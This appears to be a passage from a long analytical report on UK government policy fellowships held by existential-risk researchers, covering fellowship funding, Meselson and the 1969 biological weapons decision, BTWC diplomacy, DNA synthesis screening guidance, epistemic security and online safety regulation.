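In 2023, UKRI capped the full economic cost of a government fellowship at £170,000. This measure adds a share of a university's buildings and administration to direct costs such as salary and travel. The cap included up to £15,000 for training, events and other needs that arose during the fellowship. UKRI pays 80% of the full economic cost, up to £136,000, and the remaining 20%, up to £34,000, has to come from elsewhere.

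In the call, UKRI expected "the host institution", meaning the university rather than the host department, to cover the rest. Under the model contract, the department does not have to reimburse the university for anything, and in UKRI's 2026 call, *Sector transition*, the remaining 20% is the standard contribution of the institution that employs the fellow. Some of the £34,000 may be overheads that the university would have had anyway, but the university still recovers less than the full cost of an academic who is away for much of 18 months. A university that gives little credit for policy work therefore also has a financial reason to discourage its staff from applying.

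### How the 2021 and 2026 calls compare

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum full cost of a standard government post | £150,000, including £15,000 in later requests | £170,000 | £180,000 |
| University's 20% at the maximum | £30,000 | £34,000 | £36,000 |
| First and last phases | Up to 0.2 of full time | Up to 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Placement | 6 to 12 months, at 0.5 or more | 12 months, at 0.6 or more | 12 months, at 0.6 or more |
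| Organisations that sign the agreement | ESRC, department, university | UKRI, department, university | Department, university |

In the 2021 call, UKRI offered posts with ten government hosts, including one on nuclear weapons in the Foreign Office unit that later took Sundaram. ESRC's description of that post had almost the same wording on clearance and sensitivity review, so the Foreign Office did not devise its rules for biologists or for CSER. The nuclear post was for between 8.4 and 13.2 full-time months. The 1.2 months added in 2023 were all for preparation and follow-up, when a fellow agrees the question with officials and later publishes the answer.

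The larger change was that, by its 2025 call, UKRI was no longer a party to the agreement and supplied its model only for information. A department may now use its own contract. The model in UKRI (2026) has nearly the same clauses on publication and Crown ownership as its predecessor. But the department and the university can now vary the agreement without the consent of the funder, which had the clearest interest in seeing fellows publish. UKRI keeps some leverage, because its grant conditions override the agreement and it can still end a fellowship. Under those conditions, a university that receives a freedom-of-information request must consult UKRI and the department, which decide what to disclose. Fellows now use the department's computers by default, whereas under the 2023 model they used the university's.

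Clearance has become somewhat stricter in comparable posts. For a 2026 Foreign Office fellowship on energy, UKRI (2026) required two continuous years of residence in the last five and a completed Security Check before the inception phase. The post nearest to Marcoci's, on misinformation in emergencies at the Government Office for Science, required the baseline check, plus a Counter Terrorism Check for anyone based in London (UKRI, 2026). For a separate senior fellowship on technology and geopolitics, the Foreign Office required Developed Vetting, a much more intrusive procedure that usually takes four to eight months (FCDO, 2026). That fellowship lasts two years at 0.4 of full time, which also comes to 9.6 full-time months.

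Neither CSER fellow's post has a direct successor in the 2026 round. Most Whitehall posts must now fit the government's industrial strategy or one of its missions, such as economic growth or safer streets. A new group of fellowships on natural hazards and resilience is closer to existential risk, with posts on pandemic preparedness at the Treasury and the departments for education and the environment. Each post can cost up to £280,000, including £100,000 for research and collaboration, which the fellow may use to hire research assistants. The 2023 rules for government posts did not allow this. UKRI (2026) reported about six applicants per post in the 2025 round, with up to 16 for some, and expects to run the scheme every year until the current spending review period ends.

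## Case reports from arms control

The fullest case report of a scientist advising a government on arms control is American and more than half a century old.

### Meselson and the American biological weapons programme

Matthew Meselson was a Harvard biologist whose early experiments helped confirm how DNA copies itself. In the summer of 1963, his laboratory was running well and he had time to spare. A friend, the chemist Paul Doty, sat on an advisory committee of the new US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Meselson joined the agency as a consultant and got into the subject "purely by accident", according to an interview in Statecraft's *How to ban biological weapons*. He later told a Senate committee that he had worked there full-time for most of that summer.

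Meselson has often described a visit that summer to Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the US Army developed biological weapons. An officer told him that the army wanted anthrax because it would be much cheaper than nuclear weapons. On the way back to Washington, Meselson realised that the low cost was a reason not to develop it. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and most other countries could not afford them. If American scientists proved that a cheap weapon could kill as many people, poorer enemies could copy it, and the United States would lose more than it gained.

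Meselson spent the next few years making this case in public. A newspaper report, *Meselson says US policy spurs propagation* (1966), gives the rest of his argument. An attacker could choose from an almost unlimited number of lethal organisms, so no country could prepare defences against them all. Only general protection, such as gas masks and devices that detect microbes, was practical. Any use of these weapons also risked escalation to large-scale biological warfare, because the line between chemical and biological weapons was blurred. The United States was spending about $200 million a year on developing them. Meselson wanted it to "propagate a disdain" for such research instead, and to work towards an arms control agreement.

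In 1967 Meselson and colleagues delivered a petition from about 5,000 scientists to the White House, but President Johnson was not persuaded and policy stayed the same. In January 1969 Henry Kissinger, whom Meselson knew from Harvard, became President Nixon's national security adviser. Kissinger asked for Meselson's views, and Meselson sent him papers. In May the National Security Council began a formal review, with proposals from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's systems analysts, the State Department and the president's scientific advisers. On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. It would keep its chemical weapons but not use lethal ones first.

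The announcement did not make clear whether it covered toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Chemists can make some toxins without any organism, so the army could argue that they counted as chemical weapons. Meselson wrote another paper, this one on toxins, and in February 1970 Nixon renounced them too, however they were made.

Events helped Meselson a good deal. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a trial of nerve agent, and members of Congress began to ask what else the army was testing. The use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam drew criticism from abroad. Britain presented a draft treaty against biological weapons in July 1969, so the United States needed a position on such a treaty. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for the review. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the programme, but others in the Pentagon doubted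 the value of weapons that depended on the weather and took days to work. The U.S. State Department's *Note on Sources*, part of its official history of arms control in these years, also attributes American policy to domestic and international pressures. Meselson himself told Rezek, an editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that Nixon had little hesitation once the question reached him.

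The same arguments had failed with Johnson, so the change of president and the public controversy must have mattered a great deal. Kingdon would call 1969 a policy window. Meselson's papers probably had more effect on how far Nixon went than on whether he acted. Most of the public anger was about chemical weapons, which had killed sheep in Utah, yet Nixon gave up biological weapons. The argument about cheap weapons would explain that choice, but so would the less flattering theory that biological weapons were the part of the arsenal he could most easily sacrifice to quiet the critics. The decision on toxins is better evidence for Meselson's influence, because it concerned a narrow technical question that few voters had heard of.

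It is harder to say whether the decision made the world safer. It cleared the way for the BTWC, which opened for signature in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme.

The case is an encouraging but unusual precedent for secondment. One summer inside government gave Meselson the subject, a visit to Fort Detrick and the central argument. The decision came six years later, when Meselson was back at Harvard and happened to know the national security adviser. UKRI asks its fellows to report key impacts for up to seven years, so a delay of this length would fall just within its reporting period. Meselson was also an open advocate, whereas a British fellow would be bound by the Civil Service Code and could hardly organise a petition against government policy during a secondment.

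### The Foreign Office's arms control unit

In 2023, the Foreign Office's Arms Control and Disarmament Research Unit advertised a 12-month fellowship for a life scientist. The unit belongs to the Counter-Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, which at the time also included officials from the defence, trade and business departments. A fellow's note could therefore reach officials from several departments in the same building. Some of the unit's research analysts stay in post for years or even decades, so a fellow has much less background than they do, except in science.

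In the UKRI role description, the Foreign Office justified its request for a biologist by citing chemical attacks in Syria and the use of nerve agents in assassination attempts in Malaysia and Britain. Officials were also increasingly worried that states might develop biological weapons and that biology was moving too fast for the existing rules. The fellow would write papers and short notes, brief ministers and senior officials, travel abroad for research and run masterclasses. Applicants had to be skilled at explaining science to non-specialists, while knowledge of British policy on these weapons was desirable.

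The fellow's own projects had to fit one of two themes. The first was which trends in biology and related technologies might matter for chemical and biological weapons, and what they would mean for arms control. The second was scientific cooperation under the BTWC, which has provided for a generous exchange of biology for peaceful purposes among its members since the 1970s.

This was Sundaram's post. *Dr Lalitha Sundaram*, a profile on the website of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), and CSER's *Lalitha Sundaram* both confirm a part-time secondment to the unit. The University of Cambridge described its purpose as exploring "the changing landscape of life sciences", which is close to the wording of the first theme, though Sundaram may have worked on both. The fellowship was due to end in about April 2025.

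Sundaram does not appear to have published an account of the placement, and the Foreign Office has not said what came of it. Sundaram's later public work fits earlier interests as well as it fits the placement. Sundaram is now an assistant research professor at Cambridge's Centre for Pandemic Risk Management and at CSER, with projects on pandemic exercises, biosecurity across human, animal and environmental health, and AI and biosecurity. Gharbia, Sundaram and James argue in *Seeing the Signal Before the Storm* that biological emergencies are no longer rare shocks. The article's editor adds that prevention depends on norms and safeguards and also on people noticing early signals across fragmented systems. Nothing in the public record links the article's argument to the Foreign Office, though an arms control unit might well teach a biologist to think about signals.

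The placement was well timed. In December 2022, BTWC members had set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, and it met several times during the fellowship. Its agenda included scientific developments and international cooperation, so British diplomats needed advice on the fellowship's two themes while the fellow was available to give it. It is not publicly known whether they asked for it.

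### From laboratory practice to a negotiating position

Scientific cooperation is one theme through which research on everyday laboratory work could end up in a treaty negotiation. Article X of the BTWC, quoted on the UN disarmament office's web page *International Cooperation and Assistance*, requires members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology. Members have never agreed on how much exchange that is. *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint, points out that the treaty has no protocol or institution to settle the matter, so each state decides for itself what the article covers and what counts as compliance.

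Many developing countries want more technology and regard Western export controls as a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention's promise to share it. Western governments reply that the treaty also forbids them to help anyone make biological weapons. The help Britain offers includes two-month biosecurity fellowships for scientists from eight countries, including Moldova and Mongolia. The treaty's small UN office, the Implementation Support Unit, helps run the fellowships.

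The Foreign Office suggested that a fellow might study how scientists now cooperate and whether work under Article X reflects that cooperation. The following illustration, including all its numbers, is invented and does not describe anything Sundaram or the Foreign Office is known to have done.

1. The fellow and the host team agree on a question: what stops biologists in poorer countries from getting what they need? When diplomats wrote the treaty, exchange mostly meant posting a culture or sending a visiting researcher. Today a biologist can also download a genetic sequence and order the DNA from a company.
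2. The fellow interviews the heads of 60 laboratories in six countries. Twelve of them name export licences as their main obstacle, 33 name broken equipment that nobody nearby can repair, and 15 name other things.
3. The fellow explains the result in a two-page note. Looser export controls would remove the main obstacle for only 20% of these laboratories, and help with repairs would do so for 55%. Free data, which Britain might like to count as exchange, is of little use to a laboratory whose machines don't work.
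4. The policy team draws up options. Britain could leave its offers as they are, pay for repairs and the training of technicians, or support a permanent international fund.
5. Other officials comment. Defence staff ask whether the training could help a weapons programme, export control staff check that the offer needs no change in licensing, and the Treasury asks what it costs. The minister approves the offer of repairs and training.
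6. British diplomats present the offer in Geneva as a working paper. BTWC members decide by consensus, so a single government can block it.

The research matters most in steps 3 and 4, where the argument moves from export licences, which the two sides have disputed for decades, to repairs, on which they might agree. The finding also suits the British government, which wants to keep its export controls. An advocate of those controls might therefore leave out the 12 laboratories held up by licences, whereas an honest broker would keep them in the note and say how the 60 were chosen.

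Outsiders could read the working paper, which would probably not mention the fellow, and perhaps, a year later, an article on the interviews. They would have to guess that the two were connected.

### DNA screening and the biosecurity council

Sundaram's other government role left more of a public record. In its 2023 Biological Security Strategy, the UK government promised a council on biological security and work to strengthen the BTWC. Sundaram had helped to write evidence for that strategy from outside government. *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry* (Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues, 2022) offered the government advice from 11 academics.

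The science minister chaired the council. *UK Biosecurity Leadership Council*, a web page from the technology department (DSIT), lists 19 other members. Nine came from the industry's trade association or from companies, including GSK, AstraZeneca and Google DeepMind. A few others, including Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, worked on extreme biological risks, as Sundaram did. In January 2025 the department renamed the council the Engineering Biology Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, and Sundaram stayed on it. The new name shifts the emphasis from security towards innovation, though the council had always been responsible for both.

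The council started with the governance of DNA-based technology. A malicious customer could order parts of a dangerous virus from a company that makes DNA, so researchers have long proposed that sellers screen their customers and the sequences they order. In October 2024, about a year into Sundaram's fellowship, DSIT turned that proposal into official advice in its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024).

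Under the guidance, a seller should check a new customer's name, address and purpose, and ask for further proof, such as a publication record or a tax number. The seller should also screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. Software finds the closest known match for each stretch of 50 letters, and if that match is a listed pathogen or toxin, the seller asks the customer what the order is for. This method reduces false alarms, because dangerous organisms share many sequences with harmless ones. A seller who is still suspicious should refuse the order and tell the police. Manufacturers of machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory should build in similar checks.

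Split orders remain a weakness. The department encourages sellers to check whether a customer's separate orders would fit together, and has asked researchers to find a way to detect orders split among several companies without breaking privacy law. The larger weakness is that the guidance is voluntary, although some of the laws it refers to are binding.

It is unclear whether an existential-risk researcher influenced the guidance through the council. The timing and the council's first task fit that explanation, but the department did not name the council as an author and said only that it would work with groups such as the council on future updates. Sundaram was one of 19 members, and any minutes are not public. The role of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is clearer. Nelson and Rose, in *Report launch*, describe a workshop on the difficulties of screening that the think tank ran for the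 department in October 2023, a year before the guidance came out. In December 2025 the think tank published a cost-benefit analysis of screening. Vallance (2026), in *Genetics*, a minister's written answer to parliament, confirmed that the department had invited the think tank to present the analysis to officials and the advisory panel the following month. This shows that officials listened, but not that they changed anything as a result.

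Britain might have issued much the same guidance without any of these people. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces how screening in the United States grew from voluntary industry practice into government action, with support from both parties and from companies that wanted clear rules. The European Union and New Zealand have similar initiatives. Hopkins expects that foreign companies may adopt screening simply to sell in the American market. A new American federal policy covers only government-funded science, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The non-profit wants Congress to extend the rules to everyone else.

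DSIT and RAND Europe set out to survey buyers and sellers of DNA on whether they follow the British guidance and what stops them. In August 2026 ministers were considering a law that would make sellers check their customers, according to people familiar with the plans cited in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). Officials were worried that AI could make it easier to turn synthetic DNA into a weapon. If parliament passes such a law, many researchers will be able to say that they contributed, most of them correctly, but it will be almost impossible to tell how much Sundaram's seat on the panel mattered.

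### CSER at the weapons talks

CSER had worked on the BTWC from outside before Sundaram's secondment. Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, in *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a guide for other researchers, break the method into steps:

1. Find a weakness in how the treaty works.
2. Ask an expert on its procedures what anyone could realistically change.
3. Talk to the people involved, to learn what they expect and to gain their trust.
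4. Hold a workshop at which each participant speaks for five minutes, under the Chatham House Rule. Participants may repeat what they hear but not say who said it.
5. Write a report, in different versions for different audiences.
6. Submit the report to the treaty's UN office for circulation, and reuse it for academic and media articles.

The treaty's members meet each December, so the guide recommends that experts on biological weapons offer advice around July. The five-minute limit presumably stops a few professors from taking up most of the day. The Chatham House Rule lets diplomats speak frankly, but it also prevents anyone from later showing that the workshop changed a particular diplomat's position.

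Rios Rojas and her co-authors based their case studies on interviews with six CSER experts and one person who connects scientists with policymakers. They did not interview any of the diplomats for these case studies. They rightly advise researchers to ask what would have happened without their involvement, but they do not answer that question for the BTWC.

The University of Cambridge made a broader claim in its submission to the national research assessment. It listed contributions to the BTWC's annual meetings in 2017 and 2018, and to the 2018 UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The university gave the weapons talks half a sentence and did not say what CSER's researchers proposed or whether any government took it up. For all three contributions, it cited the final report of a UN meeting as evidence. Such a report can show that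 somebody attended or spoke, but can hardly show that they changed anything. The 2018 weapons talks ended with a list of possible guiding principles and no treaty.

The university had much better evidence for other claims in the same submission. Lord Bird, who introduced the bill on future generations, confirmed that the bill would not exist without CSER's work. The university had good reason to include a similar statement from a diplomat if it could get one, but it included none. The most likely explanation is that CSER's part in the weapons talks was small, though diplomats may also be reluctant to say publicly who advised them.

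Diplomats have vouched for the influence of other outsiders. King's College London's *Advancing transparency and building trust in biodefence* credits Lentzos, Sundaram's colleague on the biosecurity council, with shaping the agenda of high-level international discussions and strengthening how the BTWC works, citing comments from a former British disarmament ambassador in Geneva. King's chose the ambassador, so the comments are not independent evidence, but they do come from the government's side. They also suggest that a scientist can become influential on this treaty through years of briefings and reports, without a secondment.

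### Other advisers on weapons policy

The arms control unit had an academic on secondment before Sundaram. UKRI's *Policy fellow* lists Amelia Morgan of King's College London as the nuclear fellow from the 2021 round and says Morgan's work informed the government's approach to reducing nuclear risks, disarmament and non-proliferation. Like most such descriptions, it does not specify what changed.

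ESRC's job description is more specific and offered two themes. One was how to manage competition between nuclear powers, for example through measures that reduce the risk of accidental war. The other was how to prepare for disarmament when there was little prospect of it, including how inspectors could verify it and how to make it hard to reverse. The fellow would support British work at the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

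That conference took place in August 2022, midway through the placement's advertised timetable. Under Kingdon's theory, it was an ideal opportunity to influence policy. Russia then blocked the final document, six months after invading Ukraine. Even if a fellow had given excellent advice and British diplomats had followed it exactly, the conference would have failed. Judging arms control advisers by treaties would therefore be unfair to most of them. Whether the British position improved would be a better test, but the documents that could show this are mostly confidential.

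The Foreign Office has also created a more senior kind of post. The role description, FCDO's *Hybrid and Transnational Threats*, lists the spread of nuclear and other weapons among many subjects, including organised crime and hostile states. The fellow must be of professorial rank with at least ten years' research experience, and works in a national security research group rather than the arms control unit. Besides writing papers and challenging officials' views, the fellow helps to design and oversee a large programme of other people's research. The agreement from FCDO (2026) names a new kind of funder, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, a Washington-based organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. The organisation would be well qualified to evaluate the fellowships, but the Foreign Office has not announced such a study.

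The research that the senior fellows commission may affect policy long after they leave. But they need to visit an office only about once a month, so they will often miss decisions unless officials regularly call them.

Officials can also go to the academics. In 2011 Jo Dally became head of a Foreign Office team on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security, with little background in the subject, and began a Cambridge fellowship for policymakers at the same time. Dally (2013) recalled in *Jo Dally* arriving with questions about future threats and finding well-informed people to test ideas on. Such testimony from an official that academics were useful is rare in arms control, and here it came from a scheme that moved no academic into government. However, the centre that runs the scheme published the account on its own website, and was unlikely to publish a critical one.

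### Secrecy and the choice of cases

Historians can study Meselson's influence because the U.S. State Department has published documents from Nixon's review of biological weapons policy. Harvard also hosts the Meselson CBW Archive's collection *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. Nobody could have checked Meselson's account properly in 1970, before the papers were released. British departments normally transfer their records to the National Archives after 20 years and may keep sensitive ones for longer. Papers from Sundaram's placement in 2024 should therefore become public in about 2044, unless the Foreign Office holds them back.

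Until then, we can infer very little from the silence. Sundaram may have changed the British position on the BTWC and be unable to say so, or may have spent a year writing good notes that nobody used. The most important successes are probably the least likely to be disclosed, because advice on a live negotiation is more sensitive than a masterclass.

The choice of cases, by contrast, makes advisers look more influential. People tell Meselson's story because it ended well, while consultants who spent a summer at the agency and changed nothing get no such attention. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, made a two-part podcast about Meselson's story, *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019), and gave him an award the same year. At an event for the BTWC's fiftieth anniversary, Digital Watch's *Fireside chat with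 Dr Matthew Meselson* (2025), the organisers billed him as "a catalyst" of the treaty.

A hypothetical calculation shows how misleading case reports can be. Suppose that 500 scientists advise governments on weapons over several decades and none has any effect, but in 2% of cases the policy a scientist wanted comes about within six years for other reasons. Ten scientists will then have a convincing story, supported by dates and memos, and the other 490 will not write case studies. Meselson's case is stronger than those ten, because the papers show that Nixon's staff asked for advice and received it. The cases from Cambridge and King's are no stronger than those ten, because they rest mainly on what universities say about their own staff.

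A fairer test would select everyone who held a certain kind of post before the outcomes were known. The arms control unit's policy fellows would be a small but useful group. A researcher with clearance could compare drafts from before and after each fellow's comments, ask the diplomats what they would have argued without those comments, and publish only the totals.

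## Case reports from online regulation

Marcoci's placement left a fuller public record than Sundaram's, partly because online regulation is less secret than arms control. Online regulation is also less obviously connected with human extinction. Existential-risk researchers study online information mainly because it affects how well a society responds to other crises.

### The epistemic security argument

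CSER developed the argument in workshops with the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the defence ministry's research agency). According to CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, the participants worked through six imaginary crises: a pandemic, an economic collapse, a state's fake news campaign, a character assassination, ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction. They mapped who influenced whom in each crisis. The pandemic map showed hostile groups in red, groups fighting the pandemic in blue and the general public in green, and used yellow to mark where intervention could help.

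Several weaknesses turned up repeatedly. Hostile groups can spread falsehoods easily, and people receive far more information than they can take in. Closed online communities reject facts they dislike, and recommendation algorithms and language software make it harder to judge whether a source is trustworthy.

In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) based their case for epistemic security on these workshops. A democracy can respond to a crisis only if many people act together in time, and they are less likely to do so if they disagree about what is happening or whether the proposed response would work. Anything that damages the way a society produces, shares and assesses information therefore weakens its response to every kind of crisis. Existential-risk researchers add that a weak response could let a disaster grow into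 a global catastrophe.

COVID-19 offers some support for the first part of the argument. CSER blamed false cures and misinformation about face coverings, among other things, for slowing the public response. The further claim, that threats to reliable information create or worsen pathways to existential risk, is much less certain. CSER's *Elizabeth Seger*, a profile of the project's leader, describes it as a research question.

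Seger later argued, in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (2023), that a society needs a minimum level of epistemic security to cope with the risks it faces, and that this minimum is rising. This version of the argument does not depend on the internet getting worse. Suppose, hypothetically, that 70% of people follow official health advice. That is enough to stop a disease that dies out when 60% of people isolate, but not one that requires 80%, even though the public is as well informed as before.

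The main objection is close to Cremer and Kemp's warning about appeals to security. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, complain that scholars of existential risk uncritically want to secure humanity against an ever-longer list of dangers, including the spread of knowledge. CSER's recommendations included certificates for responsible sources and penalties for knowingly spreading false information. Someone would have to decide which sources deserved a certificate, and official advice can change quickly. In March 2020 the British government was advising the public against face masks, but by July it required them in English shops. An official issuing certificates that spring might well have refused one to a website that recommended masks.

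CSER warned that intervening in information systems is "fraught with unintended consequences". In a philosophy dissertation, Buzzell (2023) calls for a separate field of ethics to guide democracies in using state power against information threats.

More recent work has moved towards measures that mostly do not require a government to rule on what is true. In September 2025 the think tank Demos and the Turing Institute's security centre, CETaS, brought together 30 experts to develop four new scenarios. In one, a hostile state spreads exaggerated stories about British banks, some small but real thefts seem to confirm them, and customers rush to withdraw their money. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) lists seven priorities from the exercise, including local news, media literacy, digital signatures that verify where a picture came from, and crisis protocols for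 online platforms.

Seger adds that similar exercises had anticipated the communication failures of COVID-19 and dynamics like those of the 2024 riots in Britain. This is weak evidence of foresight, because CSER published its report in October 2020, well into the pandemic, and six broad scenarios would eventually resemble some real event. The real cases are more informative. After a fatal attack in Southport in July 2024, false stories about the attacker's identity spread while official information was delayed, and riots followed. In 2019, false rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which remained solvent. False information made both situations worse, but neither came close to a global catastrophe.

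Sam Stockwell of CETaS said in Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026) that Britain was not equipped to handle AI threats to public safety during a crisis, though AI could also strengthen democracies.

### A fellowship on the future of online regulation

The culture department wanted an economist or social researcher to look beyond its current work on online safety. In UKRI's role description, the department suggested that the fellow study one technological trend in depth, such as GPT-4, AI more generally, Web3 (a proposed internet built on blockchains) or the Metaverse (shared virtual worlds). The fellow would examine either the trend's economic effects or how people behaved when they used the technology.

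The department had questions on three subjects:

- **Cyber security.** Would more use of AI raise or lower the demand for security skills and products, and what would that mean for the British economy?
- **Digital identity.** What would it cost to make online proof of identity work for everyone, what would the benefits be, and how could standards make the market more inclusive?
- **Disinformation.** How could machine learning help to counter disinformation during elections and similar events, and how would such tools affect individuals, society and democracy?

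None of these questions mentions catastrophe. The one on disinformation is closest to CSER's work, though it largely assumes that the government should be countering disinformation and is about how to do it better.

Officials who remember Marcoci's advice could now be in any of three departments, because their work has been moved between departments. In February 2023 the government gave the culture department's digital work to the new technology department, where the Security and Online Harms Directorate hosted Marcoci, according to Cambridge Advance Online's *Dr Alexandru Marcoci*. Online safety has since moved again. Cheshire (2026), a letter on the subject from Ofcom's chair, was still addressed to technology ministers on 15 July 2026, but by 8 September the culture secretary was presenting the government's next steps to parliament, as Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records. Responsibility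 for AI went elsewhere, and Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, spoke as a minister attached to the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department.

### Marcoci's placement

When Clare Hall announced the award in October 2023, Marcoci hoped to help the department explore "how frontier AI systems will impact social and democratic institutions" and what the government could do about it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Marcoci's aim was broader than any of the department's three subjects. *Alex Marcoci*, published by CSER, later described the secondment as work on the emerging and longer-term challenges and opportunities of advanced AI, without mentioning online regulation.

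The fellowship is Marcoci's, although UKRI's grants database lists it under the University of Nottingham and does not name the fellow in its summary. The entry on meetings with policymakers links to Marcoci's profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, and the University of Nottingham lists Marcoci as an assistant professor in the same school and as UKRI's fellow on the future of online regulation. Marcoci has since returned to Cambridge.

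The grant began on 22 January 2024, about three months later than planned, and ended on 30 December 2025. It changed institutions twice, which probably explains why an 18-month fellowship took 23 months. UKRI lists the three parts at £119,852, £79,421 and £32,715. These add up to £231,988, far above the £136,000 that UKRI would pay for a government post, so the second and third are more likely to be what remained of the first at each transfer.

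If the three-month inception phase ran on time, the placement began in late April 2024. A general election followed on 4 July and the riots at the end of that month. Both fell within the department's request for research on disinformation during elections and other vulnerable events. Kingdon would have called this a policy window, but there is no public account of whether anyone asked Marcoci for help. Morris and Tofts (2026) report in *Stepping Up* that the election also disrupted many placements in that year's cohort.

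Marcoci did report one effect on the department. In the grant record, Marcoci writes that officials and think tanks had widely used advice on how to design "likelihood estimation exercises", which are structured ways of asking experts how probable something is. Marcoci had earlier worked on repliCATS, a project in which small groups of experts estimated whether published research findings were reliable. The experts first made their estimates alone, then compared reasons and revised their figures privately, and the organisers averaged the results.

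An invented example shows why the design matters. Five officials estimate the chance that a fake video of a party leader will disrupt the next election, and answer 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The average is 21%, but the middle answer is 10%. When they compare reasons, they find that the fifth official counted any fake that reached a million people, while the others counted only fakes that changed the result in some constituency. The organisers rewrite the question and ask again, so that all five officials are estimating the same thing, although they still don't know the true probability.

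If officials adopted such a method, that would be a conceptual outcome, or perhaps a small instrumental one if the department changed its procedures. The evidence is Marcoci's own statement, which the department has not publicly confirmed.

The clearest sign that the department valued the work is that it funded a £100,000 project, from February to May 2025, on real-time monitoring of how common synthetic media (images, sound and video made with AI) are. UKRI's record does not include the results. The department also bought research on the subject elsewhere, commissioning the consultancy PUBLIC in late 2024 to study the British market for deepfake detection tools, according to DSIT's *Deepfake detection technology*.

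The rest of the record includes comments on a draft European code of practice for AI, a contribution to the work of an international advisory body on AI, a talk for science advisers to the Lithuanian government, and meetings with officials from several departments and counterterrorism police. It also includes evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. That committee published its report in December 2023, before the grant began, so the secondment cannot have led to the report. Fellows report everything that might be relevant, so readers need to check dates.

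During the fellowship, Marcoci was also a co-investigator on a project testing whether AI agents could reproduce research. Open Philanthropy gave $174,000 for the project, and Cremer and Kemp had criticised the field's dependence on that foundation. Any conflict of interest was probably slight, because the project was not about regulation. Still, Marcoci was not independent of private donors, even though the secondment was publicly funded.

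Marcoci has since become a co-investigator of Evidence Exchange, a national network that helps civil servants spend time with universities. The Economic and Social Research Council is funding it with £3.75 million, according to King's College London's *King's joins new national consortium, Evidence Exchange* (2026). A network can last longer than one fellow's contacts, so Guston would probably approve of it.

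### What the Online Safety Act lets a department do

The Online Safety Act 2023 makes social media companies, search engines and some other online services responsible for dealing with illegal content and content harmful to children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice. The law treats any company that follows the codes as compliant, but companies can also meet their duties in other ways. Ofcom can fine companies up to 10% of their global revenue (IBTimes UK, *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules*, 2026).

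Ministers can propose new laws, make some regulations, pay for research and, in an emergency, direct Ofcom to act. Ofcom fills in the detail and enforces the rules. Griffiths (2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to the technology department, shows this division of work for the social media ban for under-16s that ministers had just announced. Ofcom asked the government to be as specific as possible about which services the ban would cover, and promised a technical assessment of how to check that a user is 16.

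| Measure | Who decides | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI deepfakes of politicians | Ministers and parliament | Ministers refused |
| Apply the Act to standalone AI chatbots | Ministers and parliament | Seven-week consultation opened on 8 December |
| Make platforms prepare for crises | Ofcom, through codes that go to the minister and parliament | Ofcom announced its decision in June |
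| Make platforms state publicly how they are responding to a threat | The minister, who directs Ofcom to require it | Power already in the Act |
| Give researchers access to platforms' data | Ministers, under a 2025 law | Ofcom was preparing for the task in June |
| Remove one particular false post | Usually the platform | Ofcom does not rule on individual posts |

A fellow in the department could therefore help decide whether the Act should cover chatbots, but to get a code changed, the fellow would have to persuade Ofcom.

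The law on AI-generated content depends mostly on what the content is, not on how it was made. Platforms must treat AI-generated images of child abuse the same way as photographs of it, and Ofcom tightened its requirements on such material in November 2026 (*Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026). Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences* points out that the Online Safety Act applies to only some types of deepfake. A fake video in which a politician admits to hating pensioners may be legal, and most adults who share it believe it is real.

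Chatbots expose a different gap in the Act, which was written for services where people see other people's posts. A private conversation with an AI can therefore fall outside it. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) proposes to close the gap for illegal content. According to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026), the change would also cover media generators and coding tools. The proposal would do little about a chatbot that gives millions of voters a legal but misleading account of an election, which is closer to what Marcoci set out to study.

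*Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) attributes the decision to the lack of a reliable way to tell whether AI made a piece of content. This weakness is less serious for a project that only counts deepfakes. In another invented example, a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos. In a sample of 10,000 videos, it flags 670, or 6.7%. Subtracting the 5% error rate and dividing by 0.85 (the difference between 90% and 5%) gives a true share of 2%, or 200 fakes. The department would have a useful estimate, but a ban that relied on the same detector would remove 490 genuine videos along with 180 fakes.

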